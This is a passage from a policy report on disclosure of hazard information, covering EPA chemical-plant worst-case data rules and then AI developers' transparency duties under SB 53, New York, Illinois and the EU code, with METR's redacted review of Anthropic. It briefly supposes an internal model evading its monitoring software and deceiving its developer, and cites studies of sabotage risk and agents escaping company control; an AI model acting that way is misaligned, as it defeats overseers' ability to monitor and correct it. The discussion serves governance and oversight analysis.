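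The offsite consequence analysis estimates how far a chemical release could cause harm. For the worst case, the plant assumes that the largest amount of a chemical held in any one vessel or pipe escapes in weather that disperses the cloud slowly. It can count only passive safeguards, such as a wall around a tank, which work without people or power. The plant also describes a more likely accident, for which it can also count active safeguards.

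Suppose a plant keeps chlorine in a rail tank car. All the figures for this plant are invented, except the duration and weather, which follow the EPA's standard assumptions. The last column shows where the public could find each item under the access rule of August 2000:

| Item in the worst-case entry | Invented plant | Where the public could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical in the scenario | Chlorine | Reading room |
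| Scenario | Gas escapes from one tank car | Reading room |
| Quantity released | 180,000 pounds | Reading room |
| Duration | 10 minutes | Online |
| Release rate | 18,000 pounds a minute | Reading room |
| Wind speed | 1.5 metres a second | Online |
| Surroundings | Urban | Online |
| Distance the cloud stays dangerous | 14 miles | Reading room |
| Residents within that distance | 616,000 | Reading room |
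| Public places within that distance | Schools, hospitals, a prison | Reading room |
| Passive safeguards | None | Online |

The population figure counts everyone in a circle around the plant. With 1,000 residents per square mile, this gives

π × 14² ≈ 616 square miles, and 616 × 1,000 = 616,000 people.

The wind would carry a real cloud over only part of the circle, so one accident could not reach everyone inside it. The entry also describes how bad an accident could be without giving its probability, so a reader who takes it as a forecast will be far too frightened.

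A family ten miles away would still want to know that the cloud could reach them, so they could learn where to shelter, ask the plant to keep less chlorine on site, or live somewhere else. An attacker would want the same distance and population figures to compare thousands of plants and pick the one where a release would hurt the most people. Entries for a few local plants are enough for the family, without the full searchable database that would help an attacker most.

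### The plan to put everything online

The EPA designed its form so that it could load the plans into one electronic database. Many members of its advisory committee wanted to put the database on the internet. The FBI learned of this idea in December 1997 and objected that anyone in the world could anonymously search the database for targets.

In November 1998 the EPA dropped the idea of posting the worst-case figures online. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Won't Post Chemical Casualty Data on Internet* reported that the agency had told the chairman of the House Commerce Committee that chemical plants might be terrorist targets even without the data online. But anyone could still request the database in electronic form under FOIA and post it themselves. In February 1999 the committee held a hearing, *Internet Posting of Chemical "Worst Case" Scenarios*, whose full title called the idea a "roadmap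 for terrorism".

The Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act became law on 5 August 1999, about six weeks after the first plans were due. It exempted the worst-case and alternative scenarios from FOIA for a year, during which the government had to study the risks and benefits of public access and write permanent rules for it. The exemption would have ended if the government had missed that deadline.

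The Act also required most plants to hold a public meeting about their plans or, if they were small businesses, to post a summary. They then had to certify to the FBI director that they had done so. Very few people came to the meetings, even where plants sent individual invitations.

### Two assessments that could not be compared

The Department of Justice (2000) assessed the terrorism risk and the EPA assessed the safety benefit, and both finished in April 2000. Their proposed access rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000), summarises the findings of both assessments.

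The Department of Justice concluded that the risk of an attempted attack on a chemical plant was "real and credible". Nobody had yet caused a release through such an attack in the United States, but police had stopped two plots by domestic groups in the previous two years. The Department thought that distances, populations and maps would help an attacker most, because the attacker could use them to compare sites. It thought that details of the chemical and how it might escape would help less, and that information about safeguards would help least, partly because much of it was already public.

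The EPA argued from the accident record that publishing the full plans would probably reduce the number and severity of accidents significantly. Between mid-1994 and mid-1999, the programme's 15,000 or so facilities had about 1,900 serious accidents, or roughly one a year for every 40 facilities. These accidents killed 33 people, injured 8,300 and forced 221,000 to evacuate or take shelter.

Its main evidence came from another programme, the Toxics Release Inventory, in which factories publish their routine emissions of toxic chemicals. Reported emissions had fallen 43 percent since 1988, while industrial production had risen 28 percent. Factories that the press had named as the worst polluters cut their emissions faster than other factories did.

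Industry critics answered that routine emissions are real and measurable, while a worst-case accident is hypothetical, and that cost savings and other regulations could explain the fall in emissions. The comparison also has a statistical problem, because factories that attract attention for an unusually bad year would tend to improve faster than average even without press coverage. The Department of Justice and EPA replied in the final rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000), that factories with fairly low emissions also made larger cuts after bad press. That helps their case, but it does not show that publishing worst-case estimates would prevent accidents.

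Several commenters complained that neither assessment put numbers on its conclusions. The agencies said they lacked the time and data, which is probably true. Without numbers, they had to weigh frequent accidents of known harm against an attack that had never happened but that EPA thought could do more harm than many accidents combined.

In their assessments, the EPA and the Department of Justice also disagreed about how much secrecy would achieve. The EPA noted that skilled and motivated people could estimate the worst-case figures from public data "with relative ease", but that ordinary residents would be unlikely to try. On that view, restricting the figures mostly keeps them from residents. The Department of Justice thought that many potential attackers lacked the skill to do this, and that a ready-made list would save even the capable ones a lot of work.

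### The compromise of August 2000

*Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000), a rule still in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets people read about plants' worst-case accidents in federal reading rooms, where they may take notes but not make copies. Visitors must show photo identification and sign a statement that they have not exceeded the limit of ten plants a month. The limit does not apply to plants that could affect the area covered by a visitor's local emergency planning committee, but visitors must prove where they live or work to see information about those plants.

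One person reading ten plans a month would need 125 years to see all 15,000. A group of 125 people could do it in a year, though they would all have to leave their names. The limit is therefore a reasonable defence against someone who wants to rank every plant, but it does little to stop someone who already has one plant in mind. Logomasini (2010), in *Freedom of Information or Right to Terrorize*, complained that the rule made the information available to nearly anyone.

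Local committees may show people the same pages without checking identification or counting how many plants they look up. State and local officials, including committee members, have much fuller access than the public. They can get the analyses for their own state in electronic form, and for other states on request. They may use the analyses only to prevent, plan for or respond to accidents. An official who deliberately publishes the restricted pages can be fined up to $1 million a year but not imprisoned.

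Officials may share the facts in a plan but not the pages themselves. A fire chief could write to every household saying that a chlorine cloud might travel 14 miles, but could not hand out the page of the plan that gives that number. Officials also may not publish a statewide or national ranking of plants. The EPA found in 2000 that the penalties were already scaring officials away from information they were allowed to share. Many would not obtain the analyses, in case they released something by accident.

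These restrictions do not apply to companies. A plant can publish its own analysis, and officials may then share it too. Approved researchers can receive analyses that name the plants, but cannot pass them on. Congress also told the EPA to build a database that the public could read but not copy, though the regulation only authorises the agency to build one.

The rule allowed only parts of the worst-case entry online. From those parts, the family near the invented plant could learn the wind speed and how long the leak would last, but not whether the cloud could reach them. To find that out, they would need the EPA's address lookup, which does not name the plant.

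The Act left a gap because it did not restrict the executive summary, which had to briefly describe the possible consequences of an accident. The EPA closed the gap in 2004 by dropping that requirement. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it had already taken the plans off its website, including the parts that Congress had chosen not to restrict.

The Act required the Department of Justice to study how vulnerable chemical plants were to attack and to give Congress an interim report by August 2000. The Department missed that deadline, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Public Still At Risk of Chemical Plant Attack*. The Congressional Research Service (2004) found evidence that many chemical facilities might still lack adequate safeguards. Congress did not create CFATS until 2006, so for seven years it restricted what residents could read about these plants without requiring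 most of the plants to improve their security.

### Hardly anyone visits the reading rooms

The EPA's 2025 filing *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* reports 36 reading-room visits from 2022 to 2024, apparently all at the agency's Washington headquarters, although there are 55 federal reading rooms. When the EPA asked several state and local agencies about their own reading rooms, none had recorded any visits. The EPA expects about 322 address lookups a year, more than the number of visits but still very few for a national service.

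Low use of the reading rooms may reflect difficult access rather than a lack of interest. Most require an appointment, and visitors have to know the plant's name in advance. The EPA had predicted the problem in its 2000 assessment. Local committees held chemical records on about 560,000 facilities but got only about 3,500 requests a year for them. Meanwhile, Scorecard, an environmental group's website that ranked polluters by county and explained the health effects of their emissions, had more than half a million page views a month.

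Outside groups have also rebuilt searchable databases from accident plans. In its filing, the EPA names one such site, Right to Know, and expects it to make reading-room visits largely unnecessary. It is strange for the agency to rely on this, because the site can replace a visit to see the worst-case figures only if it includes the restricted parts of the plans, and in that case the identity checks protect very little.

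### Did disclosure make plants safer?

There appears to be no good study of whether publishing worst-case analyses reduces chemical accidents. The government restricted the analyses within weeks of receiving them, so nobody could test the EPA's prediction about full publication.

The closest evidence still comes from the Toxics Release Inventory. Beierle's review for the research organisation Resources for the Future reports that releases fell by 46 percent in the inventory's first 11 years. This surprised many people because Congress had created the inventory to inform the public, not to cut pollution. A factory that cuts its routine emissions can show the improvement the next year, but a plant that reduces the chance of a rare accident may have nothing to show for it, because it would probably have gone without a serious accident that year anyway. Public pressure might work better on things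 outsiders can measure, such as how much chlorine a plant keeps on site.

Some evidence suggests that public information helps communities prepare for accidents. When the EPA widened public access to information about chemical plants in 2017, it cited two studies suggesting that information about local chemical stocks affects house prices and helps communities direct resources to emergency preparation. In 2024 it cited another study, in which well-informed communities were better prepared for accidents. Better preparation may reduce the harm from an accident even if the plant is no safer.

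### The Arkema fires

In August 2017 Hurricane Harvey flooded a plant in Crosby, Texas, where Arkema made organic peroxides, which can break down and catch fire if they get too warm. When the plant lost its main and backup power, workers moved the peroxides into refrigerated trailers, but the refrigeration failed too. Officials ordered everyone within 1.5 miles to leave, and the first trailers burned on 31 August. The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board found that fumes had drifted across a nearby highway and that 21 people sought medical attention.

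During the emergency, the head of Arkema's American business declined to give reporters the plant's accident plan or its chemical inventory. The 1999 Act did not require this refusal. It lets companies release their own worst-case analyses but does not make them release anything, even when a fire is imminent.

The plant's accident plan would not have been much help to people in Crosby. It covered sulphur dioxide and isobutylene, but not the peroxides that burned, which were not on the EPA's list. Someone who had read the plan's worst-case entry might have prepared for the wrong accident. An inventory, with some explanation of how the peroxides behave, would have been more useful to residents and to the police on the highway.

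### Rules in 2017, 2019 and 2024

The EPA has repeatedly changed its mind about the unrestricted parts of the plans. In January 2017 it gave anyone the right to ask a plant for basic information about its chemical hazards and get an answer within 45 days, which would have been far too slow at Crosby. But the agency paused key parts of the 2017 rule, and most never took effect, according to the EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026).

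In 2019 the EPA withdrew the public's right to request information, though it kept a requirement to hold a public meeting within 90 days of a serious accident. It argued that someone could combine scattered public facts to find a plant's weak points. The NRC had used much the same argument to defend its blanket secrecy at Erwin, and it has the same weakness here.

The 2024 rule restored the right to request information, but only for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant. They could request details including the plant's chemicals, accident history and emergency arrangements, and get the answers in more than one language. The EPA chose six miles because 90 percent of the worst-case distances for toxic chemicals are six miles or less. The family ten miles from the invented plant would therefore have no right to ask, although the cloud could reach them.

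The EPA also answered the security objection by citing two studies that found no sign that available information had contributed to deliberate attacks. It noted that none of the industries now in the programme had suffered such an attack since the 1970s. This is fair evidence about the risk of releasing the basic facts covered by the 2024 rule, many of which had long been available in some form, but much weaker evidence about the worst-case figures, which the government has restricted since 1999.

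### The public data tool and the 2026 proposal

Alongside the 2024 rule, the EPA opened a website, the RMP Public Data Tool, with most of the unrestricted information in the plans. For the first time in more than twenty years, residents could look up a plant on an official site without filing a request. The agency appears to have taken the tool offline in 2025. By November of that year, it was offering the unrestricted information only "on request", and its menu for finding plans listed only the reading rooms and the address lookup.

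In February 2026 the EPA proposed to replace the right to request information from a plant with its online tool, before most residents had a chance to use that right. The regulation would list what the tool must include, such as chemical names, safety data sheets, accident histories and emergency contacts. The EPA would remove the tool's map and let people search only by county or facility name. The worst-case figures would stay in the reading rooms, which the EPA now calls an inefficient way to see the rest of a plan. The proposal misstates the reading rooms' limit as ten plants a year instead of ten a month.

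For many residents, a website would be better than a right to request information from the company. They would not have to prove where they live or wait 45 days, and people ten miles away could use it too. Requiring the website by regulation would also make it harder for the EPA to take it down again. But residents would lose the right to information in other languages, and a search by county could miss a plant just across the county line. Under the proposal, anyone who wants more information would go to the local emergency planning committee. In a 2023 survey, states reported that about a third of these committees were inactive or of unknown status.

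The EPA estimates that dropping the information requirements would save plants $12.7 million a year, about 5 percent of the savings it expects from the whole proposal. The Heritage Foundation (2026) supported restricting the information further, arguing that too much transparency helps terrorists and hostile states choose targets. EDGI (2026), a comment from a group that tracks environmental data, objected that the government had removed information, making it harder for the public to comment on this part of the proposal.

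Comments on the EPA's proposed rule closed on 11 May. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) still described the rule as a proposal in August, and the EPA had apparently not issued a final version by early December. The 2024 rule therefore remains in the regulations, but it gives plants until May 2027 to start answering residents' requests. If the EPA finishes its new rule before then, plants may never have to answer those requests.

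## What may AI developers withhold today, and who sees the rest?

A chemical plant sends its accident plan to the EPA, and the government decides how much of it the public may read. Developers of advanced AI mostly publish their own safety documents and choose what to black out. A few new laws limit that choice. In the United States, only California's is in force at the end of 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the most important duties in Illinois start a year later. The European Union has a voluntary code under which a regulator receives a fuller document than the public does.

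### What California makes developers publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers companies that train frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a frontier AI framework and then a transparency report for each new model.

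The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The law is about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. A company has to follow its framework. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

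A large developer's transparency report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

The public therefore gets the framework, perhaps with parts withheld, but only a summary of the risk assessments. A company has much the same freedom in writing that summary as a bank has in writing the public section of its living will. But SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A glaring omission might break that rule, but an outsider would first have to discover it.

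### What a developer may black out

When a developer publishes a document to comply with SB 53, it may redact text when this is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. In the published version, it must describe the character of each redaction and justify it "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must keep the redacted text for five years.

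On paper this is stricter than the rules for living wills, since readers can see that something is missing and roughly why. The trade-secret ground for redaction is also narrower than FOIA's Exemption 4, which covers other confidential business information as well. But the developer decides for itself what qualifies, and it does not have to get an official's approval or send the state the original. Someone who thinks a federal agency has withheld too much can ask a judge to look at the document, but a reader of a redacted AI framework cannot use a public-records request to get pages the state does not have.

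The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations. The five-year rule probably matters most here, because it preserves the evidence an investigator would need to decide whether a redaction was necessary.

### Models that stay inside the company

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, meaning when it makes the model available to somebody else. By then, it may have used the model for its own research for months. For that period, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

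Suppose a company finds in March that a model it uses only internally can sometimes get around the software that monitors it. If the company assesses this as a catastrophic risk, a summary should reach the state by about June. The company's public framework describes how it manages such risks in general, but not this finding, and the public may never learn of it if the company never releases the model. If the model had instead deceived the company outside a test in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, that would be a critical safety incident, which the company must report to the state within 15 days.

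Only office staff with a specific need to know may see documents about internal use. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, includes a provision exempting both the summaries and the incident reports from California's public-records law. SB 53 requires the office to review the incident reports but not the summaries. It also does not require a published finding on either, comparable to the letters that bank regulators write about living wills. From January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised totals for the incidents it has reviewed.

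### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act copies much of this, including the redaction rule almost word for word. The final text (New York State Senate, 2026, bill S8828) requires a developer to describe its practices "in detail", a phrase California's law does not use. The confidential summaries go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. They are due every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule, and the office may pass them to other government bodies. It can also write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

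Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

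The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and may restrict notes and copies. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

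Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets the redacted copy. If officials ask to see the report, the developer may still redact it on the same grounds as any other document. Oddly, a private firm hired by the developer will see more than the government does. But the same law exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public-records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes.

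The auditor also checks only whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks, reports and disclosures, so a company could comply fully with a weak framework and get a clean report. Still, an auditor who can compare the published framework with the original should be able to tell whether the redactions were necessary. California and New York don't require anyone outside the company to check this.

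### The European code

The European Commission published the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a company that signs the code gives the Commission's AI Office its full framework within five business days of confirming it. The company also sends the office a report on each new model that could pose systemic risks, the EU's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the company supplies an interim version. The company may not redact either document for the AI Office, except where national security law requires it.

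The public has a weaker claim. Signatories publish summarised versions only if and as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would undermine their safety and security measures, as well as sensitive commercial information, a broader category than trade secrets. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the EU's AI Act and show its compliance in another way. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents from it.

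| | Public | Regulator | Auditor or evaluator | Nobody outside, unless the company agrees or an authority compels it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Framework and model reports, with redactions | The same, plus confidential summaries of internal-use risk and incident reports | None required | Redacted passages, and the full risk assessments behind the summaries |
| New York (RAISE, from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | None required | As in California |
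| Illinois (SB 315, main duties from January 2028) | As in California, plus a summary of the audit and a redacted audit report | As in California, plus the redacted audit report | Everything reasonably necessary to check compliance, without redactions | Material the auditor does not need |
| EU code (signatories only) | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary | Full framework and model reports | Outside evaluators test most new models, with access adequate for the tests | Underlying data and internal papers not included in the reports |

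The European arrangement is closer to the one for living wills. The American states give the public more of the original text than Europe does, but they give the regulator much less.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed recent example of supervised access arose outside these laws. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let the nonprofit evaluator METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The speedup matters for safety because a developer whose models do much of the work of building the next ones might advance faster than anyone can test the results.

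Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over that period. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

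METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 percent. If the rate has exactly doubled and the 80 percent figure is right, a simple reading is that Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

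The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests of AI ability. Anthropic keeps its own version, which includes models it has not released. METR's figures varied a good deal with the method:

| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
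| The same index, across other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the findings, notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. Access to unreleased internal models made that much harder to argue.

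### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. The report opens with that disclosure. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential material that could help rival developers move faster.

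METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. The state laws allow for this difficulty by limiting a developer's duty to describe its redactions, but they do not apply here because METR wrote the report and Anthropic's rights came from their agreement.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

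METR also reviewed part of a risk report Anthropic had published in August. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says the report is 186 pages long and credits the company with revealing a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. He adds that this is good news only if Anthropic is not silently leaving out the worst.

In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, where Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly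 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR thought Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is supposed to alert the company before the risk becomes serious. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote separately that the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already.

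The public sentence was defensible as worded, since 1.97 is less than two, and a regulator would probably struggle to call it materially misleading under SB 53. But it left out the company's doubt. Readers had no way to notice the omission because, unlike a redaction, a sentence written more confidently than the company's private estimate has no visible mark. The difference became known only because METR could read both versions.

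### What a reader can conclude

A reader can be fairly confident that Anthropic's progress has sped up. Every figure for the speedup in METR's public analysis is above 1x, an outside group with unusual access concluded that progress has sped up, and Anthropic broadly agrees. The size of the speedup is less certain. The public analyses alone allow anything from 1.1x to 2.9x, and METR's best guess of about 2x rests partly on redacted evidence.

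Readers have to take the forecasts even more on trust. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Independent economists and engineers therefore cannot check that analysis, which may be the most important part of the report for anyone deciding how quickly to act.

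Publishing everything might not settle the argument either. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it. That uncertainty is a reason to let more experts see the evidence, though not necessarily the public.

METR might be reluctant to criticise Anthropic, which decides whether to invite it back. But METR did criticise the August report, and had criticised an earlier one more harshly. It also disclosed how much the conclusions depend on the redacted material, which is more useful to readers than the usual note that a document omits confidential material.

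News coverage can omit these qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the result by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks, used a different baseline and had a wide range.

### Why a count of redactions can mislead

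Some earlier reviews let readers count redactions, or at least list them. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would sabotage the company's work. METR received a version with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), from an October 2025 pilot, also drew on redacted and unredacted drafts.

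Anthropic's February 2026 risk report looked better by this measure. It had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). But the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal research tests and a survey of how staff used the model. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

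METR reviewed the argument and wrote in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). The survey had a small sample and crude answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

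So one report contained too little information for the public even though nothing was redacted, while another with five redactions may have been adequate. The number of redactions depends on how much a company puts into the document.

Other developers have also accepted reviews with redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents inside those companies could escape the companies' control. METR stated that none of the four had redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where the report explicitly noted it. This puts readers in a much better position than readers of the November report, even if the companies removed some text.

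In 2025 METR also redacted parts of its public report on OpenAI's GPT-5. METR's Lucas Sato said the redactions covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some background about an interim report METR had given OpenAI. He said none affected METR's conclusions or tone. He considered the redactions acceptable for a public report that METR had not intended as robust formal oversight, a qualification that matters more as governments start to rely on such reviews.

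Anthropic also had a Claude model check the draft of its August report. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the review took 24 minutes and began by acknowledging the conflict of interest. A model can search far more internal records than a visitor can, so it might catch omissions that METR would miss. But Anthropic trained the model, chose what it could read and wrote its instructions. The public wording about a factor of two also remained after this check.

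### Developers' reasons and critics' replies

AI developers give some of the same reasons for secrecy as nuclear and chemical companies. One is the danger of helping attackers, which is clearest in computer security. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had told the US government first and were withholding the methods.

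Anthropic gave a different reason for redacting the METR report. Pip White, who runs the company's business in the UK and Ireland, wrote to a House of Commons committee on 4 December that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee had asked for the full report, but she declined to provide it or the omitted information. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

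This reason for redaction serves a public interest as well as a commercial one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on companies to slow down, and a published account of how to double the speed of AI research would help them speed up. But the same redaction also protects the company's lead over its rivals, and an outsider cannot tell which purpose a particular deletion serves. Bank and chemical regulators hold the full plan and can form their own view. In this case METR saw the evidence, but it cannot overrule a redaction.

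The committee's chairman, Liam Byrne, answered the same day. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public, but argued that Anthropic could still share the report with a committee in confidence. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced the concern that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

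Byrne's first argument is strong, because a parliamentary committee does not build AI models. Anthropic could reply that every extra reader increases the chance of a leak, and that politicians have less experience guarding technical secrets than METR. That might justify letting members read the report only in a locked room, as Illinois will allow for auditors, but it is a weaker reason for refusing them access altogether.

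Mowshowitz was more forgiving about the public version. He would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them acceptable if the report could not have been published without them. He still wanted Congress to see the full report and supported journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. But a company that voluntarily lets in an evaluator, and then receives a subpoena for what the evaluator saw, may be less willing to let one in again. Its competitors have not opened their records to the same extent, so Congress would have nothing comparable to request from them.

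## Which features of these regimes transfer to AI developers' plans?

Several proposed rules for AI developers borrow from the regulation of banks, nuclear plants or chemical plants. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), borrows mostly from finance. It calls for a federal team to examine each leading developer, much as the Federal Reserve continuously supervises the largest banks. Developers would publish their safety frameworks and file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI is automating their research.

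The research organisation RAND studied seven American security regimes, including CFATS and the rules for nuclear plants. One option in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) closely resembles CFATS. A developer would register, receive a risk tier and submit a security plan, which the government would review, approve and inspect. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws on nuclear energy and other fields for its proposals on safety documentation.

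It makes sense to judge the features of these regimes separately rather than copy a regime whole, since a legislature could adopt one feature and leave out the rest. Mitch and colleagues say they do not regard the seven regimes as best practices, because political compromises may have shaped some of their features. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) argues for borrowing the design of bank regulation after 2008, but only "with explicit translation". Zhang (2026) gives a reason to be wary of the bank model in particular, writing that "nobody seemed to bother" with living wills in the panic of March 2023.

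### Public contents, full filing and published verdicts

Bank regulators give every bank the same list of topics for its public summary, but GAO and Treasury researchers found the summaries hard to compare. California has a similar list of ten topics for AI frameworks. These frameworks are also hard to compare because each developer sets its own thresholds and tests, so two companies can both report that a model is below the threshold for cyberattacks and mean different things. A law could still require developers to report a few facts in a fixed form, such as which version of the model they tested, whether its safeguards were on, and whether anyone outside the company repeated the test.

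Automatic filing of the full plan would probably make a bigger difference. Bank regulators can compare a public section with the full plan because they hold both, but the chemical security office collected thousands of plans and approved none for five years. The EU's voluntary code provides for full filing, while the American states get mainly summaries and incident reports. Staffing is one obstacle to full filing. Contracts are another, because developers often use other companies' data under confidentiality agreements. Martinez points out in the American University Business Law Review that SB 53 allows redactions only in published documents, so a developer that sends a risk assessment to the state might breach one of these agreements. But such agreements usually permit disclosures required by law, so a clear duty to file would cause developers less legal trouble than an optional arrangement.

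In 2016, outsiders learned from the letters on living wills that five banks had failed their reviews, while the plans themselves stayed confidential. No American AI law requires an official verdict on a developer's framework, although Illinois will require a published summary of each audit. The RAND option includes public disclosure of noncompliance. ARI's plan for the confidential research filings is more cautious, with an annual report that combines information from all the companies. Combined figures can hide who failed, as with the NRC's totals for mock attacks, which don't show outsiders which plant failed. They might not even protect AI developers, because there are so few that readers could guess which ones the figures described. The main obstacle to a verdict on each company is that officials first need a standard to judge it by.

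### Reasons for secrecy, vetted readers and storage

The Erwin and Oconee cases suggest that a legal definition limits secrecy better than a vague label. SB 53 names the grounds for a redaction, but one deletion can protect both the public and the company's profits. OpenAI's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows the company to redact or summarise results where necessary, "such as to protect intellectual property or safety".

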